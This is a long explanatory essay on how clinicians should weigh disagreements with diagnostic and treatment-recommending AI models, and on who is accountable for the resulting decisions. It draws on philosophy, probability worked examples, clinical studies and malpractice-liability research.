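The equal-weight view is a special case of a more general rule. Suppose a clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability c and a model does so with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

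probability that the model is right = q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + c(1 − q)]

| Clinician's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Chance that the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 60% | 27% |
| 95% | 90% | 32% |

If the clinician and the model are equally accurate, their judgements deserve equal weight. The other rows show how quickly the balance shifts as their accuracy diverges, so the accuracy figures have to come from patients like this one. If the clinician and the model tend to make errors on the same patients, they will disagree less often, but when they do, the more accurate of the two is even more likely to be right.

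### A dermatologist and an algorithm

Grote and Berens applied this debate to medicine in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2020). In their example, as Pozzi and colleagues recount it, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. The dermatologist doesn't know how the algorithm reached its answer, so can't tell how much weight to give it. Even so, Grote and Berens write that "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice", because developers probably trained and tested the algorithm on the opinions of several experts.

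By this reasoning, when the dermatologist disagrees with the model, it is more like disagreeing with a panel than with one colleague. A panel's average opinion is usually better than a single member's, but a model trained on that average will reproduce any mistake that most of the panel made.

Pozzi and colleagues class this as a mild form of deference. They attribute a stronger form to Bjerring and Busch (2021), who hold that a doctor has an epistemic duty to align her verdict with that of a superior AI system, but fear that doing so would undermine patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens also have reservations, arguing that when nobody can assess how reliable a particular diagnosis is, the uncertainty may undermine clinicians' epistemic authority, their standing as people whose medical judgement others have reason to trust.

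### Why a model may not be a peer

Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons. If one says a shadow on a scan is an old scar, the other can ask to see last year's scan. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) argue that a doctor cannot disagree in this way with diagnostic software that gives no reasons. If she accepts its diagnosis, she relies on something she can't confirm, and if she rejects it, she can't fully explain why.

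Funer (2022) argues in *The Deception of Certainty* that a doctor's advice is legitimate only if her patient can question her reasoning. A patient who does not follow the medicine can still ask what the advice rests on and whether it fits his circumstances. On Funer's account, the doctor cannot offer him that chance when the advice comes from a model output she does not understand herself.

Funer also reports a reply by the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that good evidence of reliability is enough and points out that doctors prescribe lithium without knowing exactly how it works. Similarly, a doctor who thought a patient had no fever should reconsider after a thermometer reading of 40°C, even though the thermometer gives no reasons for it. A model that can't give reasons may not be a peer, but its output can still deserve a lot of weight. Language models can now answer questions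 about their advice, which weakens the objection somewhat, although a plausible answer may not describe how the model produced the advice.

A more serious problem is that a model's competence can be uneven. A doctor who reads ordinary scans well will usually notice if a scan belongs to someone else. A model can be better than clinicians overall but worse for one group, as with the transplant patients. Its average accuracy is therefore a weaker guide to its accuracy for the next patient than a colleague's would be.

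Clinicians and models also rarely have the same evidence, which they would need to count as peers. In the clot case, the model can compare the patient with many similar ones, while the doctor has heard that the patient had a bad experience with anticoagulants and worries about bleeding.

### Three rules for disagreements

A hospital could let the clinician's view prevail, or it could follow the model unless the clinician gives a specific reason for an exception. Kempt and Nagel propose a third rule, the "rule of disagreement". The physician makes a diagnosis and compares it with the model's. She goes ahead if the two match, and asks another physician if the model's diagnosis is too far from hers.

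| Rule | Time | Errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's view prevails | Only the time to read the output | The clinician's errors remain | Clearly the clinician's |
| Model's view prevails unless the clinician gives a specific reason | A short explanation for each exception | The model's errors remain unless a clinician can say what is wrong | The clinician may have to defend a decision she disagreed with |
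| A second clinician is consulted | A colleague's time for each disagreement | Errors that clinician and model share go unnoticed | The clinician's, with a colleague's reasons to draw on |

In an invented example of 1,000 patients, a clinician is right 80% of the time and a model 85%, and their errors are independent. Both are right about 680 patients and both are wrong about 30. They disagree about the other 290, of whom the model is right about 170 and the clinician about 120.

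Always following the clinician gives 800 correct decisions, and always following the model gives 850. If the clinician can give a specific reason for an exception in 40 of the 290 disagreements, and is right in 30 of those, following the model in all but those 40 cases gives 870.

Under the third rule, the second clinician must settle at least 191 of the 290 disagreements (66%) correctly to beat 870. A colleague who is right about 80% of all patients may not manage this, because the disagreements probably include many of the harder cases and the two clinicians share much of their training. At ten minutes each, the second opinions would take about 48 hours. In septic shock there may be no time for a second opinion, so a hospital using this rule would still need to specify what happens in the meantime.

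None of the rules helps the 30 patients whom the clinician and the model both get wrong. Kempt and Nagel hold that a physician needs to justify her decision when a second opinion contradicts it, but has no reason to suspect a mistake when the second opinion agrees. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, reply that the burden of proof is the same in both cases. Their objection matters most when the model was trained on the decisions of doctors like the one consulting it, since the two are then likely to make the same mistakes. A hospital could guard against this by also getting a second opinion on a random sample of cases where the clinician and the model agree.

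The third rule also fails if physicians see the model's diagnosis before they make their own. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn that a physician could work backwards to a diagnosis that fits the machine's. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis. The second physician should probably also judge the case before learning which view was the colleague's and which was the model's.

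Rules that favour the model make it hardest to hold clinicians responsible for decisions. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026), ten of 11 cardiologists interviewed in the Netherlands said that clinicians should remain fully responsible when they use AI. But one made an exception for strict directives that prescribe one action above a certain score and another below it. This interviewee did not think cardiologists could still be responsible if such directives left them no choice.

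In the clot case, all three rules may miss the point, because a second doctor could easily prefer, say, a short course of anticoagulant, and the guidelines would not show that either doctor was wrong. Pozzi and colleagues argue that people should first establish what kind of disagreement they have, and that both sides may be wrong or partly right. If the doctor and the model disagree about how likely the patient is to bleed, better evidence might settle it. If the risks of bleeding and of a growing clot are finely balanced, the patient's fear of bleeding is a good reason to choose monitoring.

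### How far one output should move a clinician

When the question is whether a patient has a disease, probability theory gives a more precise answer than any of the three rules. Suppose a clinician puts the probability at 20%, and the model's output is positive. If the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%, its likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. The clinician should multiply the odds by this number:

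new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 6 gives 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

This is correct only if the model's evidence is independent of the clinician's. Suppose she suspects the disease because of a fever and a raised white-cell count, and these also make a positive output more likely. Among patients with these signs, those without the disease will trigger the model far more often than healthy people generally do. If 40% of them trigger it, the ratio is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. The odds then rise only to 0.375, a probability of 27%.

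The same calculation in numbers of patients shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a well-calibrated clinician gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of having the disease, so that 20 of them have it.

| | Independent evidence (ratio 6) | Mostly the same evidence (ratio 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease and a positive output | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Patients without the disease and a positive output | 8 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
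| Probability after a positive output | 60% | 27% |
| Probability after a negative output | 10% | 14% |

If treatment is worth its risks only above 40%, the clinician should treat after a positive output in the first column but not in the second. The model's published accuracy could be the same in both. To find out which column applies, a hospital would have to record clinicians' estimates before they see the output, then calculate the ratio separately for each group of patients with similar estimates. Without such data, a clinician can at least ask herself how much of what worried her is also among the model's inputs, an overlap that the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues missed.

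If the model is well calibrated and already uses almost everything the clinician knows, it is easier to start from the model's probability and adjust only for what the model lacks. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability of disease, or odds of 1.5. The clinician knows one fact the model didn't use, and it is three times as common in patients without the disease as in patients with it. Dividing the odds by 3 gives 0.5, or a probability of 33%. A clinician with nothing to add would stay at 60%, even if her own first guess was 20%.

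### Accepting the model only when it agrees

Some clinicians accept the model's output when it matches their view and reject it when it doesn't, so they make the same decisions they would have made without it.

| Clinician's own decision | Model's recommendation | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | Treat | Treat |
| Treat | Do not treat | Treat |
| Do not treat | Treat | Do not treat |
| Do not treat | Do not treat | Do not treat |

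If clinicians accept the model's output only when it agrees with them, no patient gets a different treatment, even though the hospital pays for the model and clinicians spend time reading its output. The model can still make them more confident, and so worse at judging risk. In the example of independent evidence, the output is negative for 80 of the 100 patients and positive for 20. A clinician who puts each patient's risk at 20% lowers her estimate to 10% for the 80, because the model agrees with her that the disease is unlikely, but leaves it at 20% for the other 20. Her estimates then imply that 12 patients are ill, when 20 are.

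If a model's negative output is a reason to be more confident that a patient is well, a positive output must be a reason to be less confident. So clinicians who would dismiss the model whenever it disagreed with them shouldn't be reassured when it agrees.

### Negotiating with treatment advice

Clinicians' actual behaviour is more varied than this. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they decided how to treat real past cases of sepsis with advice from a model called the AI Clinician. The model sorts each patient into one of 750 states every four hours. For each state, it recommends whichever of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) it estimates will most reduce deaths.

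The researchers found four patterns of behaviour. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, while others accepted at least part of it in every decision. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The rest followed some parts of a recommendation and rejected or delayed others, which the researchers call negotiating. A clinician might give the recommended fluid, for example, but wait before starting a vasopressor.

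Negotiation, in which the clinician accepts only part of the model's recommendation, can be good medicine because the clinician may have a reason to object to just one part of a treatment plan. But it creates a problem that doesn't arise with a yes-or-no diagnosis: the model's estimate applies to the whole combination, so nobody knows whether following half of it is better than following the full recommendation or the clinician's original plan. The study also could not show whether the clinician or the model was right, since the best treatment for a patient with sepsis is usually unknown, even afterwards.

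### Advice as material for reasoning

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied how AI information affects clinicians' thinking. They presented four complex sepsis cases, three with AI support and one without, to 25 doctors training in intensive care. The software found the 100 most similar patients in past data. Depending on the display, it used their records to give a risk score, point out unusual features, show what earlier clinicians had done or recommend a plan.

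Doctors often used the software to confirm a view they already held. They rarely accepted advice that contradicted their first assessment, and did so only after something surprising in the output made them reassess the patient. All six doctors who saw a recommendation to withdraw one patient's second vasopressor accepted it, but most doctors who had not seen it were also leaning towards withdrawing the drug.

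Doctors sometimes explained a case better when they rejected the advice. One disagreed with a suggestion to withhold fluids and vasopressors and, while explaining why, identified a possible kidney complication of liver disease that would require a higher blood pressure. Others adapted a plan, for example by agreeing that a patient might need another vasopressor but waiting to see how she responded to fluid.

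The software had the most influence when it mentioned an option that doctors had not considered. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine did so. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. The displays affected decisions without requiring any doctor to defer to the model. The study doesn't show whether the diuretics would have helped, and a display could also prompt doctors to consider a poor plan.

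Several doctors preferred a small trial of treatment to choosing between their own judgment and the model's. They would give a limited amount of fluid and watch the blood pressure because, as one intensive care clinician put it, "response to treatment is diagnostic information". When a trial is safe and the result comes quickly, it can settle a disagreement better than a second opinion.

### Gut feeling in cardiology

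In 2020 and 2021, Drogt and colleagues interviewed their 11 cardiologists, along with 20 patients, about ARGUS, an algorithm that uses routine health records to rule out coronary artery disease. The tool was still in development, so the answers are expectations. Five cardiologists and nine patients said that a clinician should check the output and be able to overrule it. Two cardiologists and three patients defended overruling it because of a trained gut feeling. One cardiologist would "always overrule the system" if something felt wrong.

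That policy is easiest to defend when ARGUS estimates a low risk and the cardiologist is worried, since the usual result is an extra scan. But some cardiologists said they would trust the system if it confirmed their intuition, and didn't need it when they were certain of a patient's risk. One described finishing with an obese smoker with diabetes in two minutes. Consulting a model only in doubtful cases saves time, but it can't correct mistakes the doctor feels sure about.

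Drogt and colleagues note that doctors often see coronary disease as a male condition, and that intuitions based on this view can harm women. One woman in the study recalled about five different diagnoses and three week-long hospital stays before she learned what was wrong. Doctors who are confident in such a case most need a second judgement, and a model can offer one if it has not learned the same bias from their records.

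Future doctors seem to favour the clinician's judgement even before they have clinical judgement of their own to defend. McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, surveyed students in Munich in October 2019, during their first days at medical school. Students separately rated statements about what should happen if a physician and a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm disagreed about treatment. Of 833 students, 687 (82.5%) agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, and 70 (8.4%) agreed that the algorithm's should. On a patient's right to choose, 251 of 823 (30.5%) agreed that the patient should decide.

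The participants' median age was 19, and about two-thirds did not feel well informed about AI in medicine, so the result provides little evidence about clinical experience. But it suggests that people prefer a doctor's judgement partly because of ideas about a doctor's role that they hold before they start training.

### Which side to doubt

A disagreement is evidence that either the clinician or the model has made a mistake. In a variant of Christensen's restaurant example, the friend announces that each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. There is no need to compromise, because such an implausible answer is almost certainly a mistake. Models can also produce implausible answers. According to Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, critics have found that early models for sepsis treatment recommended nonsensical actions and undertreated the sickest patients.

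When the output is less extreme, whether a contradiction suggests that the model has failed depends on how often a working model would contradict the clinician in this way. Suppose a model works properly for 950 of 1,000 patients and fails for the other 50, perhaps because of faulty data, and that it contradicts the clinician in half of the failures. If she is certain, with good reason, a working model might contradict her in only 2% of cases. That gives 19 contradictions when the model works and 25 when it fails, so a contradiction more likely than not means that the model has failed. If she is only leaning one way, a working model might contradict her in 20% of cases. That gives 190 contradictions when the model works and the same 25 when it fails, so the chance that a contradiction means the model has failed is only 12%.

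The calculation depends on whether the clinician's certainty is well founded. If she is wrong as often when she feels certain as when she is only leaning one way, the 12% figure applies in both cases. A fact that a colleague could check is therefore a better reason to doubt the model than how certain she feels, as in broken-leg cases.

The clinician has more reason to doubt herself if researchers have tested the model on patients like this one and she can't identify any relevant information that it lacks. She also has more reason if she rarely sees the condition, or if the output leads her to notice a result she had overlooked. One disagreement should seldom change her general trust in the model much, because good models and good clinicians both make errors. Repeated disagreements of the same kind are much better evidence of how far to trust it, provided she follows them up until the correct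 answers are known.

### Explanations

Explaining why a model produced its output might help a clinician decide whether to doubt the model or their own judgment, but explanations can also mislead. In the 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues found that explanations made clinicians more confident in their decisions and more likely to see the AI as useful, but did not appear to change how often their decisions matched its recommendations. They also cite earlier work in which explanations increased trust in a model even when that trust was undeserved. A wrong prediction can come with a sensible-looking explanation, and most clinicians who saw the highlighted X-rays tested by Jabbour and colleagues did not recognize that a model was biased.

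Explanations seem more useful when they direct attention to something the clinician can check. In the study of reasoning cues, one display listed how a patient differed from similar patients and mentioned a history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluid. Her latest heart scan had shown no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the display looked for further evidence and concluded that the old problem had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the software would have suggested. A list of features that the patient shared with similar patients did not visibly influence anyone.

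Sivaraman and colleagues could not establish whether the extra fluid was the better choice, but the doctors had a question they could answer from the record. A general statement of the model's confidence would not have given them one. If Melissa Beebe's sepsis alert had pointed to the white-cell count, for example, she and a doctor could have considered the leukaemia before anyone drew blood.

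## Who is accountable for the decision

When a patient is harmed after a clinician disagrees with a model, the clinician has to explain what happened, because nobody can sue or discipline a model. Many clinicians conclude that anyone who must answer for a decision must also be free to make it. Unlike the arguments from intuition and individuality, this argument does not depend on whether the clinician or the model predicts better. A nurse could accept that a sepsis model is right more often than she is and still object to being blamed for an error that her employer forbade her to correct.

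The argument shows only that the same party should make the decision and be accountable for it. A hospital could meet the objection by leaving the decision to clinicians, or by making the decision itself and accepting responsibility for the result. The objection applies to arrangements in which the model in effect decides and the clinician takes the blame.

### Blame, discipline and compensation

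People use "accountable" for several different things.

| | Who judges | Must a patient have come to harm? | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Patients, colleagues, the clinician's own conscience | No | Blame, loss of trust |
| Professional discipline | A licensing board or professional body | No | A warning, or loss of the licence |
| Malpractice liability | A court, or the parties in a settlement | Yes | Compensation, often from an insurer or employer |

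A doctor who ignores a serious warning out of laziness deserves blame even if the patient recovers. A licensing board may punish her, but the patient has no injury to claim compensation for. By contrast, a hospital may have to pay for a nurse's mistake even if no manager could have prevented it.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain that a patient who sues in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Courts judge the breach against the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether the doctor met that standard after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts appoint their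 own medical experts, whose opinion is often decisive.

### Control and knowledge

Many philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Both conditions go back to Aristotle. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial lacks knowledge. But the driver loses that excuse by having skipped the car's inspection, and the nurse by not having read the label.

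Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, applied these conditions to the AI Clinician, the program that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. A doctor decides whether to follow each recommendation, but she cannot change how the program reaches it or be sure that it reflects her aims. Electronic records do not capture all the fluid that patients lose or retain, so the program might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. It might also base a recommendation on a bizarre blood result that a doctor would dismiss as a laboratory error. And because it does not use the patient's earlier states, it could recommend sudden dose changes that go against usual practice.

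The doctor's knowledge is limited too. She can't see how the program weighed the 48 features it takes from the record, and experts still disagree about the best treatment for sepsis.

Habli and colleagues accept that the clinician has the control and knowledge needed to be accountable for the final choice, but they think leaving this choice to her creates a dilemma. If she takes the time to work out her own plan, the program adds little. If she accepts its advice blindly, she has even less control and knowledge.

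A doctor could check only what the program is likely to have missed, such as signs of excess fluid, and accept the rest. This takes less time than making the whole plan herself, and she can fairly answer for what she checked. But she needs to know what the program leaves out and how often it is wrong for patients like hers. Only the developer and the hospital can find this out, so she is not at fault for not knowing it if they don't tell her.

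The two conditions therefore support part of the clinicians' argument. A doctor whose hospital orders her to follow the output has no control over the decision, so it would be unfair to blame her for it. But the conditions do not show that she should be able to override the model whenever she likes.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives that name to people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. MIT Technology Review quotes Elish comparing such people to a "liability sponge".

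Elish based the idea on well-known accidents and how the media covered them. One was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame went to the pilots, though years of automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues made a similar argument about medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that clinicians could draw liability away from the companies that make AI, as a heat sink draws heat away from an electronic component. The clinician's role shrinks to checking recommendations for obvious mistakes, while the law still treats each decision as the clinician's own.

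Suppose a clinician has one minute to approve or reject each of 400 recommendations in a shift, and the model is wrong about eight of them. In the time she has, she can spot only two of the eight errors. Although she could have rejected any of the recommendations, she has signed off on six wrong ones.

The argument is weaker for decisions that clinicians have time to discuss, such as whether to operate on a bowel tumour. It also holds only if people will blame the clinician for following bad advice, which researchers can test.

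### Eight malpractice scenarios

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors Price, Gerke and Cohen asked when a US doctor who receives advice from AI would be liable. They considered eight scenarios, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right, and whether the doctor follows it. According to *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, they concluded that doctors would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care and this injured the patient.

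| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Patient injured? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and right | Follows | No | No |
| Standard and right | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Standard but wrong | Follows | Yes | No |
| Standard but wrong | Rejects | No | No |
| Non-standard but right | Follows | No | No |
| Non-standard but right | Rejects | Yes | No |
| Non-standard and wrong | Follows | Yes | Yes |
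| Non-standard and wrong | Rejects | No | No |

A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation of non-standard treatment is liable if the advice was wrong, while a doctor who rejects it is not liable either way. Suppose an AI recommends non-standard treatment for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them, and the wrong treatment always causes an injury. Doctors who follow the advice injure 20 patients, who could all sue successfully, while doctors who reject it injure 80, who could not. A doctor who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would therefore reject the advice, even though this injures four times as many patients.

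Price and colleagues therefore thought that the safest way to use AI was to confirm decisions doctors would have made anyway. A model used this way changes nobody's treatment, as shown in the earlier table of clinicians who accept only advice they agree with.

The incentive would change if AI became part of the standard of care, as Price and colleagues expected it might, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. HealthExec, another trade site, reports that they thought courts would probably accept reliance on AI as a defence long before they held doctors liable for rejecting its advice. The table shows what each stage would mean for the 100 patients.

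| What the law accepts | Successful claims if doctors follow the AI (20 injured) | Successful claims if doctors reject it (80 injured) |
|---|---|---|
| Only standard treatment | 20 | 0 |
| Standard treatment or the AI's advice | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI's advice | 0 | 80 |

In the last row, doctors have a good reason to follow a model that is usually right, but they also have a reason to follow it when they can see that it is wrong. The 20 patients injured by its errors would have no claim against the doctor, so they would get compensation only if the hospital or the developer had to pay.

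### Experiments on following AI advice

Juries may not reason as Price and colleagues expected. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) turned the four scenarios in which the patient is injured into an experiment with about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each participant read one version of a story in which an AI system advised a doctor on the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability.

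Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with laypeople in both countries and with German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint.

| Treatment given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
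| Non-standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The first two rows differ, so jurors considered more than whether the care was standard. In 2020, rejecting the AI's advice lowered the doctor's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, while giving the non-standard dose lowered it by only 0.68. Jurors rated a doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice as more reasonable than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. In 2023, this difference was not statistically significant in any group. Rejecting unusual advice therefore did not clearly protect doctors in these experiments, contrary to what Price and colleagues predicted.

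Among US adults, the penalty to a doctor's rating for going against the AI fell to 0.42 points in 2023. Rejecting a recommendation for standard care still lowered the rating significantly in every group. A doctor who does this departs from both the AI's advice and usual practice, so she would need a very good reason.

The patient always came to harm, so Tobia and colleagues treat the AI's advice as wrong where the doctor followed it and right where she rejected it. Participants may therefore have been punishing doctors for rejecting advice that turned out to be right. They also heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with other jurors. About a third of those who completed the 2020 study failed comprehension checks or were excluded for other reasons, although including them did not change the results. Participants gave ratings rather than verdicts, so we can't tell how many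 of these doctors would have lost in court.

### Radiologists who miss what AI finds

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

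| The case of the missed brain bleed | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

People judged the radiologist most harshly when the AI had been right, even though the radiologist's mistake was the same each time. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right. Telling them about the AI's errors made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

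This information matters because a jury normally hears about only one alert. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and ten show a bleed. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 89 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one true alert will face a lawsuit only over the missed bleed. Jurors who don't know about the 89 false alarms may think she ignored a reliable warning.

In a further experiment, 282 people judged the brain bleed case, and their judgments also depended partly on when the radiologist had looked at the scan. The AI had flagged the scan each time. When the radiologist had looked only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which was published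 in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, gives the counts.

The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study. Reading the scan first therefore seems to remove most of the penalty, though the two figures come from different groups of people. But it takes longer, since the radiologist reads every scan twice.

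Across the experiments, participants judged doctors more harshly for rejecting an AI that was right. They did not do so when doctors followed an AI that was wrong, which is the situation in which doctors fear becoming a crumple zone. However, participants judged only the doctor, so the experiments cannot show whether they would have preferred to blame the developer or the hospital.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says that radiologists now have reason not to contradict AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist may therefore be afraid to override the AI even when officially free to do so. This caution leads to unnecessary scans, tests and worry for patients.

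### Courts and professional codes

Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study how courts judge them. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and the rest can take years, so a hospital may have replaced a model long before a court rules on a case involving it.

Professional codes are clearer about who must answer for a decision. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, quote the International Code of Medical Ethics, under which physicians are responsible for their individual medical decisions and must not change a sound professional judgement on instructions that conflict with medical considerations. A doctor could cite the code against a manager who orders her to follow a model to save money. The code helps her less if the manager gives the order because the model is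 more accurate than she is, since her judgement may not be sound when the model disagrees with it.

Doctors disagree about where the law should place responsibility. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

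### The FDA and independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical software to regulate partly by asking whether a clinician can check it. Under a 2016 law, decision support software for professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
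3. It supports a professional's decision or makes recommendations about it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. For the fourth, it recommends that developers state which patients the software is for and which data it uses. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, with enough detail for a clinician to judge whether the data represent her patients. The software should point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

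The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. An alert for sepsis or stroke is therefore a medical device, and so is a tool that predicts heart attacks and similar events in the next 24 hours. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a comparable tool that predicts such events over a longer period. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

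Treating a sepsis alert as a device brings it under the FDA's oversight but doesn't determine who is liable if the alert is wrong. The FDA's guidance does undermine the idea that a clinician's review makes urgent recommendations safe. If clinicians are unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a sepsis alert, courts should hesitate to blame them for not doing so.

Clinicians may not have time to review every recommendation, even when no single decision is urgent. A nurse who receives 20 alerts in a shift and spends five minutes reviewing each one loses an hour and 40 minutes. The FDA exemption depends on whether the software is intended to let clinicians review its recommendations, not on whether they have time to do so. When the FDA checks a product less, patients rely more on a clinician's review that may never happen.

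Hospitals could make the task more manageable by dividing it. A committee could examine the training data and test results once, before anyone uses the model, and clinicians could then concentrate on facts about the patient. The clinicians who used the TREWS sepsis alerts already worked much like this.

### Responsibility for a refusal

People who favour deference reply that clinicians also have to answer for the harm they do by rejecting good advice. Funer and Wiesing make this point by comparing doctors with patients. A patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason, or for none, because the decision concerns her own life. Doctors have professional freedom only because it helps them serve patients, so they have no right to be arbitrary. They may not simply ignore an AI tool that demonstrably leads to better decisions for patients, but they may, and sometimes must, reject a recommendation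 if they have arguments that it isn't the best one for a particular patient.

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that AI cannot bear moral responsibility and that clinicians should keep authority over decisions. But they write that refusing without justification to use a tool that reduces errors would be a failure of professional responsibility.

Responsibility depends on control and knowledge. A doctor who follows bad advice from a model can say that she did not control how the model reached it, but she can't say this if she rejects good advice, because the refusal was her own decision. She also usually knows her own reasons much better than the model's. Clinicians who demand the freedom to override a model are therefore also asking for more responsibility.

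A bad result doesn't prove that a refusal was irresponsible. Suppose a doctor overrides a model for reasons that turn out to be right in 70 of 100 similar cases. Her overrides are good on the whole, but the other 30 patients may be harmed, and any lawsuits will come from them. To judge her fairly, a court or licensing board would have to ask what she knew at the time and whether that justified her decision. The same test should apply when she agrees with the model. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians wrongly accept an AI's confirmation of their own mistake in 5% to 30% of decisions.

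### Sharing liability

Clinicians are often not the people best able to prevent an error.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The developer knew that the model was unreliable for patients with leukaemia but didn't say so | Developer |
| The hospital used the model for children, although it was built for adults | Hospital |
| A nurse had one minute to check each alert | Hospital |
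| A doctor followed advice to give fluid to a visibly waterlogged patient | Doctor |

Habli and colleagues want developers and safety engineers to share moral responsibility for harm to patients, although they admit that neither group, like clinicians, fully meets the conditions of control and knowledge. They also want developers to keep updating the safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a hospital received a warning and did not pass it on, an updated safety case could help show that the fault was not the clinician's.

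*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of the position in the UK and Ireland in 2020, found that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. A developer can argue that its software only gave advice and that a qualified professional made the decision. This defence is reasonable if the professional had the time and information to reject the advice, but much weaker if the developer sold the software as a way to save that time.

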